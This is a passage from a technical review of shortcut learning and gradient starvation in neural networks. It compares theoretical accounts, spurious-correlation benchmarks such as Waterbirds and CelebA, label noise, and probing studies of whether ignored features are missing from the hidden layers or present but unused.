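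Puli and colleagues prove that neither condition is necessary. Their theorem can hold when the model has fewer weights than training examples and the shortcut adds no information, provided the minority is small enough. The result depends on the noise inputs. They note that Ahuja and colleagues (2021), who assumed no noise inputs, concluded that ordinary training learns only the core feature, as in the two-feature example.

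An experiment with images fits this account. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below 5, with colour matching the label 90% of the time. On clean images, the networks learned colour first and later relied mainly on the digit's shape. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the networks relied more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. The noise may have hidden the digit's shape, or it may have given the networks an easier way to memorise the images whose colour didn't match the label.

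### Starvation or the max-margin solution?

Starvation describes how a model changes during training, while the max-margin solution is where a linear model would end up after unlimited training. When the two features always agree, both give the same split of the margin between them. In the linear example with sizes 3 and 1, the split is 9 to 1 throughout training and in the max-margin solution.

In the XOR task, LaBonte and Muthukumar identify the max-margin network as one that uses only the core feature, yet their theorem describes a network that relies entirely on the shortcut. This reliance comes from the course of training, in which the shortcut grows faster at first and then suppresses the gradient for the core feature.

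Puli and colleagues' theorem covers the opposite case, giving conditions under which the max-margin solution itself favours the shortcut. The proof compares the sizes of different sets of weights and doesn't involve shrinking gradients, so a model that reached the max-margin solution would still depend on the shortcut even if every gradient stayed large during training.

Starvation can help explain memorisation, because noise competes with the core feature to correct the large errors that the shortcut leaves on minority examples. Suppose the model in Puli and colleagues' experiment has made the best use of the shortcut and learned nothing else. Its error is then about 0.9 on a minority example and 0.1 on a majority one, so the average is 0.18. In one unit of gradient flow on the average loss, the core feature would raise every margin by about 0.18, while the noise in each minority example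 would raise that example's own margin by about 0.27. The noise therefore does more than the core feature to correct the minority examples, and once their margins are positive, their errors no longer push the core feature up.

Gradient starvation describes a slowdown in learning, but it doesn't establish whether the small gradients that remain will eventually correct the model. The max-margin account settles this for linear models with separable data, but training may approach the max-margin solution so slowly that the result is little guide to a network after a normal amount of training. The account also depends on the loss. Training with squared loss doesn't generally lead to the max-margin solution, so the account doesn't explain the shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

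Like the max-margin account, the 2021 theorem on starvation concerns the end of training. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues (2004) that the final direction of a linear model approaches the max-margin solution as weight decay shrinks towards zero. Both theories therefore describe the same end point when there is very little weight decay.

Neither theory implies that longer training is always better in practice. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the ordinary model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data came from the 13th pass through the data. Its losses on the majority and minority groups were similar, at about 0.4. In another run with different settings, losses were higher on the minority group than on the majority group, and worst-group accuracy was 20 percentage points lower.

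### Does randomness in training help?

Li, Gai and Zhang offer a different theory of how a network might move from a shortcut to the core feature. They borrow a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. In their model, each training example is a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. An example's payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update.

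The game has two stable outcomes, one where every example pushes towards the core feature and one where every example pushes towards the shortcut. Occasional random switches between strategies determine which outcome lasts. Under the paper's conditions, training on the whole dataset at once leads to the shortcut, because the core strategy does better only when more than half of the examples already follow it. Training on small random batches leads to the core feature, because some batches happen to contain mostly examples that follow the core strategy, and the strategy does better in those batches even if it is rare overall.

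The conclusion depends heavily on Li and colleagues' assumptions that separate parts of the network already represent the two features, that training uses squared loss, and that examples move towards whichever strategy has the higher payoff. They base the last assumption on an analogy with evolution and don't derive it from gradient descent.

In a test of this prediction on the coloured digits, both methods fitted the training data perfectly. On test images where colour was still right 90% of the time, accuracy was 97.10% with the whole dataset in each step and 98.06% with batches of 128. If every mistake fell on the images with the wrong colour, accuracy on those images would be about 71% and 81%. The higher accuracy with small batches agrees with the theory, but both networks had clearly learned a good deal about shape. Smaller batches also mean many more updates in each pass through the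 data, so their advantage could come from the extra updates instead of randomness.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the network trains in random batches and still relies on the shortcut, so random batches alone are not enough. But their batches are very large, so the gradient varies little from one to the next, and the theorem leaves open whether the noise from small batches would help.

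## What goes wrong when the data change?

When a shortcut stops agreeing with the label, a network that relies on it can make confident mistakes even when the core feature is clearly visible. Researchers study this on a few standard datasets. Ordinary training fails on all of them, but for several reasons, and starvation explains some of the failures much better than others.

### Four standard tests

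Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of forest, so the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

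The same researchers used CelebA to test whether networks rely on gender to predict hair colour. Blond men, the rarest group, make up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary networks averaged 94.8% accuracy on CelebA but only 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, they averaged 97.3% and got 60.0% on the worst group.

The task in CivilComments is to classify comments from online forums as toxic or not. The shortcut is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race, because comments that mention one are more often toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts, reports that ordinary training gives an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

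Colored MNIST is artificial. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes the recipe:

- Give each handwritten digit a label that depends on whether it is below 5.
- Reverse that label at random in 25% of the images.
- Colour each digit red or green, so that colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set.

An ordinary network trained on both training sets scored 87.4% on them and 17.1% on the test set. *Gradient Starvation* reports corresponding figures of 91.1% and 23.7%.

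### The baseline depends on who runs it

Results for ordinary training vary so much between studies that a single number means little. The table shows worst-group accuracy from the studies above, Puli and colleagues, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

| Study and settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
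| Sagawa and colleagues, one pass through the data | 25.0% | 6.7% | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong weight decay | 37.8% | 21.3% | – |
| *Gradient Starvation* | 40.35% | – | – |
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings, long training | 41.1% | 60.0% | – |
| *WILDS* | – | – | 56.0% |
| Puli and colleagues, best accuracy averaged over classes | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Puli and colleagues, best worst-group accuracy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
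| Idrissi and colleagues, best worst-group accuracy | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% |

Sagawa, Pezeshki and Idrissi all trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CelebA, yet their worst-group accuracies range from 25% to almost 80%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose the learning rate, the weight decay and when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires validation images labelled by group, so they used knowledge of the shortcut to select the "ordinary" model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 percentage points across four datasets.

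When Puli and colleagues compared two selection rules in one study, the choice of rule made a difference of about 15 points on CelebA but less than 2 on Waterbirds. This is probably because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so even an average gives the minority group half the weight. In CelebA's validation set, blond men are rare, so a model can fail on most of them with little effect on the average.

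The 72.8% is also subject to chance, since it is the mean of only two runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A remedy that reached 75% on CelebA would look like a large improvement over 40.35%, a small one over 72.8%, and a decline from 79.7%.

The problem is worse where data are scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept their validation sets small and just as biased as the training data, to match the conditions of many medical projects. They found that choosing between models becomes unreliable with so few minority examples.

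### Colored MNIST doesn't need starvation

In Colored MNIST, colour is the best predictor of the training labels. In the two training sets combined, colour matches the label 85% of the time, while the digit's shape matches it only 75% of the time because of the reversed labels.

An ideal classifier would combine colour and shape by adding their log-odds. A feature that is right with probability p contributes log(p/(1 - p)) in favour of the label it points to, which is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour and log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape. The log-odds can be added because errors in colour and shape are independent once the label is known.

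| | Log-odds for the label that colour indicates | Confidence | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape agree | 1.73 + 1.10 = 2.83 | 94% | 67.5% | 30% |
| Colour and shape disagree | 1.73 - 1.10 = 0.64 | 65% | 32.5% | 70% |

Both sums are positive, so the ideal classifier always follows colour. It scores 85% in training and 10% on the reversed test, although it has learned exactly how informative the shape is. It would also follow colour if it were trained only on the set where colour is right 80% of the time, since log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 is still more than 1.10.

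The networks scored 17.1% and 23.7% on the test, higher than this ideal classifier. They also scored above 85% in training, so they had memorised some of the images with the wrong colour. Memorisation may have made their test predictions erratic, or they may have sometimes relied on shape rather than colour. In either case, the low test scores are not evidence that they underused shape.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* says that the dataset's design makes any method that minimises training error tend to exploit colour. The dataset was meant for methods that compare training sets and detect that colour is less reliable in one than in the other. It is weak evidence for starvation, because any model that does well on the reversed test must give up some accuracy on the training distribution. Versions in which the shape always gives the right label, like the one Marty and colleagues used, avoid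 this problem.

### How much signal does the shortcut remove?

Waterbirds and CelebA are better tests of starvation, because the bird's body and the person's hair are supposed to determine the label. But starvation also requires the shortcut to fit most of the labels, and the published group counts give a rough idea of how many it can fit. If a classifier has learned only how common each label is, and one label has frequency p, its average error, meaning the probability it gives to the wrong label, is 2p(1 - p). If it also learns the shortcut, the same formula applies separately to the examples with each value of the shortcut. The fraction by which the average error falls is the share of the core feature's learning signal that the shortcut removes.

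| Dataset | Average error from label frequencies | Average error with the shortcut | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.36 | 0.09 | 75% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.50 | 0.26 | 49% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.23 | 9% |
| CivilComments | 0.201 | 0.198 | 2% |

In Waterbirds, the background removes three quarters of the signal, so starvation could substantially slow the network's learning about birds. The results of Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with a delay followed by partial recovery. After one pass through the data, the network correctly classified about 7% of the worst group in both training and testing. After 300 passes with the same settings, it correctly classified all of the worst group in training and 60.0% in testing. Longer training had taught it something about birds that held for new images, and it had memorised the rest. But label imbalance may also help explain the low early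 accuracy, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images and a barely trained network will tend to predict the more common label whatever the background.

CelebA is different because gender alone predicts hair colour poorly. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that used only gender would label every image "not blond". It would be right for 85% of the images, while real networks reach about 95%, so they must have learned a good deal about hair.

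Learning gender cuts the average error on men from 0.16 to 0.04, but raises it on women from 0.32 to 0.37. The network therefore keeps getting a strong signal about hair colour from the women. Starvation could still matter if blond hair looked so different on men that the network had to learn it separately, but these results don't show that it does.

A simpler explanation is that gender changes how much evidence from the hair it takes for the network to answer "blond". Without that evidence, the log-odds of "blond" are -1.14 for a woman and -3.88 for a man. Suppose the hair in a picture adds 2.5. The total is 1.36 for a woman, or 80% confidence that she is blond, and -1.38 for a man, or 20%. A network that combined the evidence like this would miss many blond men even though it used hair colour. The explanation works only if hair often gives weak evidence. If the visible hair always determined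 the label, the network could give it enough weight that gender made no difference.

In CivilComments, knowing whether a comment mentions an identity barely reduces the error in predicting toxicity. In the counts of Idrissi and colleagues, which combine all the identities, 16% of comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Particular identities may predict toxicity better than this average suggests, but it is hard to see how such a weak feature could starve the other features.

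These figures compare average errors at one point and leave out everything else a network can learn. Still, they suggest that a shortcut can do great damage without fitting the labels well. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) measured the damage directly by comparing a model trained in the ordinary way with one trained with extra weight on small groups. The measure was how much probability each model assigned to the correct labels in the worst test group. On a log scale, the reweighted model's advantage was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and 0.80 for Colored MNIST. CelebA shows the most damage, although its shortcut removes very little of the learning signal. Part of its score may come from the overall rarity of blond hair, since reweighting also corrects for that.

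Bell and colleagues also found that results on one dataset often don't hold on another. The method that did best on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) describes Waterbirds and CelebA as very simple tests, with two classes and a shortcut that networks learn very early. An earlier version of that paper, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), adds that comparisons are inaccurate when networks start from pretrained weights, as they usually do on these datasets. A pretrained network can already respond to birds and hair before training on these datasets begins, whereas the theory of starvation is mostly about features a network has yet to learn.

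### Noise in the labels

The core feature determines the label less completely than the people who design these tests assume. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled 1,000 CelebA images and disagreed about blond hair in 101 of them. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same face, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. In 112 of these pairs, CelebA labels one copy as blond and the other as not blond.

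If at least one label in each of those 112 pairs is wrong, the error rate among these images is at least 1.1%. Even a rate this low could matter, because the training set has about 67,000 non-blond men and only 1,387 blond ones. If 1.1% of the non-blond men were mislabeled as blond, they would number about 740, more than half of the blond group. Wu and colleagues did not check the blond men separately, and the real errors may fall mostly on women or on borderline shades. But some of the apparent errors on blond men could be correct predictions scored against wrong labels. An ideal classifier would also rely on gender when hair color is ambiguous.

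Waterbirds may have a similar problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the dataset's species and marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three are landbirds under the rule that Sagawa and colleagues give. If the training labels contain the same errors, a network that recognised every species perfectly would still be scored as wrong on these birds, and the smallest training group has only 56 images.

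### Small changes and misplaced confidence

Data can also change in ways that leave the shortcut still predicting the labels. *Gradient Starvation* argues that a network that ignores useful features will be fragile even then, because its boundary may run very close to the examples. In the crescents problem, the gap between the classes is only 0.1 wide for a straight boundary, so such a boundary cannot be more than 0.05 from the nearest points on both sides. A curved boundary can stay farther from both classes.

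Large margins don't rule out this fragility, because they measure the network's score and not the distance to the boundary. Starvation also doesn't always shrink that distance. In the linear example with features of sizes 3 and 1, the 9-to-1 split puts the boundary about 3.16 from the examples, the greatest distance possible for a linear boundary, while using the strong feature alone would give 3. The fragility therefore depends on a curved boundary that the network could have learned but didn't.

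Pezeshki and colleagues tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When they used an attack algorithm to find small changes to each test image that would cause a mistake, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.2% to 14.3% on CIFAR-100. This shows that the networks were fragile, but not that they had ignored useful features. Indirect evidence for starvation comes from a penalty designed to prevent it, which made the networks less fragile. However, Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks resisted attacks while still ignoring the vehicles, so a more robust network doesn't always use more features.

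A network that has starved a feature also tends to stay confident when that feature changes. In the crescents problem, a point can lie far outside the usual vertical range of its class and still get a confident label, because the network uses only its horizontal position. Pezeshki and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

They found a related problem in Colored MNIST when they tested a trained network on coloured images with no digit. Colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in training, so the network should have been about 85% confident. Instead it was almost completely certain, with an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.00. When colour and shape conflict, confidence should be even lower, at 65%. If a network is nearly certain from colour alone, a digit's shape is unlikely to change its prediction, and users can't tell from its confidence that the two features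 disagree.

Memorisation could also cause this certainty. A network that memorises its training images, including those with reversed labels, can keep reducing cross-entropy by enlarging its logits. That would make it overconfident even if it had weighed colour and shape in the right proportion.

### When ignoring features helps

A linear model shows how starvation could protect a network from overfitting when the new data resemble the training data, as Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture. With 1,000 training examples, one reliable feature of size 3 and 298 inputs of random noise, the noise adds about 0.3 to the margins on average for every 9 units that the reliable feature adds. When the average training margin reaches 5, only about 0.16 of it comes from noise. The reliable feature has reduced the errors before the model could memorise much. Without that feature, the model could only memorise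 the noise.

Results from Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this account, though they don't isolate the effect of gradient starvation. With standard settings, their CelebA network fitted almost every training image and scored 94.8% on test data. Strong weight decay kept it from fitting the rare images, and its training accuracy on the worst group, blond men, fell from 99.9% to 40.4%. Its average test accuracy rose to 95.8%, while its test accuracy on the worst group fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. The network with strong weight decay is therefore the better choice if future photographs resemble the training set, but not if accuracy on blond men matters most. Both networks misclassified most of the blond men in the test set.

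The conjecture has less direct support. If starvation strongly protected against overfitting, preventing starvation should lower accuracy on ordinary test data. The penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues designed to prevent starvation barely changed this accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starvation may offer little protection on that dataset, or the penalty may limit overfitting in some other way.

### Hospitals and current models

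The best-known failures outside artificial tests come from medicine. Delzer and Bender describe a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers helped to predict it. Other networks that appeared to detect cancer were using staining patterns that came from a particular laboratory or scanner.

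In the pneumonia case, as in Colored MNIST, the shortcut carried real information about the label. An X-ray doesn't always show whether a patient has pneumonia, so an ideal classifier for the training data would also use how common the disease is at each hospital. The network may also have neglected signs of disease in the lungs because the markers had already reduced its errors, but its failure at a new hospital doesn't show that it did.

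*WILDS* tested ordinary networks on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals mentioned earlier. The networks scored 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a hospital not included in training. The second score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some of the drop could arise because the new hospital's images are harder to classify, which *WILDS* acknowledges as a weakness of this kind of comparison. *WILDS* doesn't examine which features the networks had learned.

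Recent tests of larger models also show the failure without establishing its cause. *SpurLens* (2025) showed Waterbirds images to several open multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text, and asked whether each image contained a waterbird, listing the kinds of bird that count. Every model did noticeably worse when the usual background was missing. The cause is even harder to identify here, because the models had not been trained on Waterbirds and any link between birds and backgrounds came from their general training data. *SpurLens* also warns that the pasted images look unnatural, which could itself cause errors.

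*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses the dataset, and includes a prompt that tells the model Qwen3-VL to ignore the background when it names the type of bird. Such a prompt can show whether a model can ignore the background when asked, but not how training made the background influential. To test for starvation, researchers would need to train the same model with and without an informative background and compare how well it learned the birds' features.

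## Is the ignored feature missing from the network, or present but unused?

Gradient starvation could prevent a network from learning the ignored feature, so that its hidden layers hold nothing about the feature that a classifier could use. Alternatively, the hidden layers could represent the feature, but the last layer could give it too little weight to change the prediction. Either network makes errors when the feature it relies on is misleading, so accuracy can't tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because retraining the last layer could fix the second network but not the first.

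### Probing the hidden layers

The last layer of a classifier is usually a linear model that takes the hidden units' activations as input. To find out what the hidden layers contain, researchers freeze them, discard the last layer's weights and train a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations. The probe's training data must break the link between the shortcut and the label, for example by including equal numbers of examples from each group. Otherwise the probe may learn the shortcut again. If the probe predicts the core feature on new examples, the feature is decodable from the activations.

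A probe can score highly on a feature that the network didn't learn in training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed networks with random starting weights. Some of their images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In another set of images, a probe could identify colour perfectly from the same layer. Random layers transform an image but keep much of its information, and a probe can learn to extract some of it. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score from an untrained network or from one trained on data without the core feature.

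A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may encode the feature in a way that a linear probe can't read.

### Evidence that the feature is missing

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties always predicted the label. When colour and shape were both reliable, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture were both reliable, shape was easier to decode than texture. This order matched that in untrained networks, where colour was the easiest to decode and texture the hardest.

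In some layers, the ignored feature was even less decodable after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. Starvation alone wouldn't cause this, since a missing gradient would leave the weights unchanged. But training changes the weights for other reasons, and features unrelated to the label became less decodable too.

The clearest case for the strong reading comes from their test with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the reliability of the easy one. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples used the hard feature when the easy one was uninformative, so it could learn the hard feature. When the easy feature was 80% reliable, the network relied more on that one. An ideal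 classifier would still follow the hard feature whenever the two disagreed, because the hard feature's log-odds are 2.20 and the easy feature's are 1.39.

Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that used it. Nonlinear probes, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better. Yet probes could recover individual inputs with about 80% accuracy, even those in the half whose feature didn't predict the label. The hidden layer held some information about the XOR's inputs, but the network had not combined them.

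### Evidence that the feature is unused

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for image classifiers. They trained copies of a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds whose backgrounds predicted the label more or less reliably, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the birds against a plain grey background.

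| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

An informative background made the network much worse on ordinary pictures but barely changed how well it recognised a bird on its own. The logit for a picture was also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore outweigh the bird even if the network has learned the bird well. The earlier calculation for blond men in CelebA used the same kind of addition.

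Kirichenko and colleagues turned the probe into a remedy called deep feature reweighting. They kept the hidden layers of an ordinary network and trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy, weighted by the size of each group in training, fell by about four or five points.

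Retraining the last layer worked even when the hidden layers had learned from data with no minority examples. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%. The retraining itself still needed minority examples.

Qiu and colleagues found that, in their tasks, separate groups of hidden units learned the shortcut and the core feature. Retraining the last layer mainly lowered the weights on the shortcut units relative to those on the core units. Retraining helped most early in training, when the core feature was already partly decodable but had little effect on the predictions.

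Another way to test for starvation is to see whether a method designed to resist shortcuts produces better hidden layers. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network scored 68.8% on the worst group and the group DRO network 90.6%. After both last layers were retrained on balanced data, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the special training methods tested beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. If the shortcut had kept ordinary networks from learning the core feature, group DRO should have kept a clear advantage.

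Kirichenko and colleagues describe a similar result by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) for domain shift, where the test data come from a new source. Ordinary training produced good hidden layers, and a last layer trained on data from the new source did well. Rosenfeld and colleagues called training the last layer this way "cheating", because in their setting no data from the new source is available for training.

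### How much comes from pretraining?

Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before being trained on images of birds with misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the pretraining from the training on birds. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 before and after they retrained the last layer on balanced held-out data.

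| How the hidden layers were trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after retraining | 73.1% after retraining |

On Waterbirds, most of what the probe finds comes from ImageNet pretraining. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy after retraining is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Starvation could explain this, but so could the small training set of about 4,800 images. The comparison doesn't include a network trained from random weights on images whose backgrounds don't predict the label, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

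Izmailov and colleagues found the same dependence on pretraining. One large network had been pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species. It scored 94.0% on Waterbirds before its hidden layers had trained on that dataset and 94.3% afterwards. They concluded that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns better features. The choice of network and pretraining mattered far more than weight decay or the length of training. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had better worst-group accuracy after retraining.

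CelebA gives better support for the weak reading. A network that started from random weights reached 85.0% after retraining, so it had learned a lot about hair despite the shortcut. But by the earlier estimate, gender removes only about 9% of the learning signal for hair colour, so starvation should be mild in this dataset anyway.

### A perfect shortcut and random starting weights

Starvation should be most severe when the shortcut is always right and the network starts from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, showing a digit (0 or 1) above a harder image. The harder image, which always determined the label, was another digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck).

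When the upper digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time, probes decoded the lower image almost as well as a network trained on lower images alone could classify it. When the upper digit always predicted the label correctly, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Probes could still decode lower images of digits and clothing with high accuracy, but not those of vehicles.

A control experiment changes how these scores should be interpreted. The researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone, then probed them for lower images that were absent from training.

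- For 7 or 9, the probe scored 92.5%, compared with 99% for a network trained on the full pictures.
- For clothing, it scored 92.1%, about the same as for the full pictures.
- For vehicles, it scored 61.4%, again about the same.

For clothing and vehicles, the network shows no sign of having learned anything about the lower image from its presence in the training pictures. Whatever it learned for recognising a 0 or a 1 was just as useful to the probe. This supports the strong reading, even for clothing, where the probe's score alone would suggest the opposite.

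Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating starvation in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example in their test paired one of ten kinds of handwritten digit with one of ten kinds of photograph, and either one alone was enough to determine the label. The digit and the photograph went through separate ResNet-18 networks that were joined only at the last layer, so the digit could affect what the photograph's network learned only through the shared error.

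| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
|---|---|
| Digits informative throughout | 51.9% |
| Same hidden layers, new last layer trained with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Digits shuffled throughout | 88.5% |

The informative digit lowered the network's accuracy on photographs by 36.6 points. Training a new last layer recovered 13.2 of those points, so part of the ignored feature was present but unused. The other 23.4 points were lost because the rest was missing from the hidden layer, at least in a form that a linear classifier could use. Both explanations therefore hold in the same network, with about two thirds of the loss in the hidden layers. This estimate could be somewhat off, since the paper reports no probe of an untrained network and the new last layer trained for only 20 passes.

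### Many copies of the simple feature

If the hidden layers contain both features, it's not obvious why the last layer would favour the shortcut. Addepalli and colleagues propose the feature replication hypothesis, which is that the network stores a simple feature in many hidden units and a complex one in only a few.

In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained to tell coloured images of the digit 1 from those of the digit 5. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and only 4 had one that high with shape, although shape was the better predictor of the label. The network was 99.9% accurate on images like those in training and 59.1% accurate on images with random colours.

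Suppose two features have the same size and both always agree with the label, but the hidden layer contains d copies of one and only one copy of the other. The max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights, gives every unit the same weight, so the copied feature contributes d times as much to the margin. In the earlier linear example, a feature three times as large supplied nine times as much of the margin, and nine copies of a feature would have the same effect.

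With 26 exact copies of colour and 4 of shape, the last layer would give colour 6.5 times as much weight as shape. On images with random colours, the output's correlation should be about 0.99 with colour and 0.15 with shape. Addepalli and colleagues measured 0.81 and 0.61, so shape got much more weight than the number of copies suggests. One likely reason is that colour sometimes predicted the wrong label in training, which this calculation leaves out. The hypothesis explains why the network favours colour, but the number of copies doesn't accurately predict how strongly.

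The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the network makes more copies of the simple feature. Starvation offers one possible reason. Early in training, when the errors are large, many units can start to respond to the easy feature. By the time any unit starts to respond to the hard one, the remaining error may be too small to make others do the same. Qiu and colleagues add that in their XOR-like tasks, once a unit's shortcut weights are large enough, the shortcut alone determines whether the unit is on. The gradient contributions to its other weights then cancel, so the unit gets no gradient towards the core feature. In a small network, such units could use up the capacity needed to learn the core feature at all.

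### Which layers are responsible?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage a shortcut causes. They divided several image networks into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative, and measured the error on clean test images.

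They did this in two directions. In one, the early blocks learned from clean data and the later ones from shortcut data, and the accuracy this recovered measures how far the early blocks are responsible for encoding the shortcut. In the other, the data were swapped, and the accuracy still missing measures how far the early blocks have lost the core feature, which the paper calls forgetting. The table shows each part's share of the total accuracy loss for a pretrained ResNet-18, with a shortcut that almost always predicted the correct label.

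| Dataset and shortcut | Measure | Blocks 1 to 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a prominent digit in the corner | Encoding | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 3% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Waterbirds, background | Encoding | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 2% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| CelebA, gender | Encoding | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| | Forgetting | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

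The networks encoded the shortcut in earlier blocks and lost the core feature in later ones. The dataset and the architecture mostly determined where they encoded the shortcut. They encoded the digit in the corner, a simple visual pattern, in early blocks and gender in late ones.

Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute most of the forgetting to the last layer. On CIFAR-10, training only that layer on clean data removes 76% of the damage, so the hidden layers must still contain most of what the network needs, which makes "forgetting" a misleading word. Across four architectures and three datasets, the figure for pretrained networks ranged from 67% to 88%. This favours the view that the ignored feature is present but unused, although a smaller part of the loss is in the hidden layers.

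The hidden layers contribute to the problem as well as the last layer. When all the hidden layers learned from clean data and only the last layer learned from shortcut data, the network avoided at least 82% of the damage in every case. The last layer relies heavily on the shortcut only when the hidden layers make it prominent, which fits the replication hypothesis. The researchers couldn't trace the problem to any one block. A single block trained on shortcut data usually did little harm by itself, because the blocks around it adapted.

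The shortcut did more damage when the network started from random weights. On CIFAR-10 with the digit in the corner, it raised the pretrained ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3%, and a clean last layer would bring the error back down to about 9%. When the same network was trained from random weights, the error rose from 7.0% to 48.4%, and a clean last layer would bring it down only to about 18%. A clean last layer would therefore leave about 11 points of the added error, compared with about 5 for the pretrained network.

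### When each reading applies

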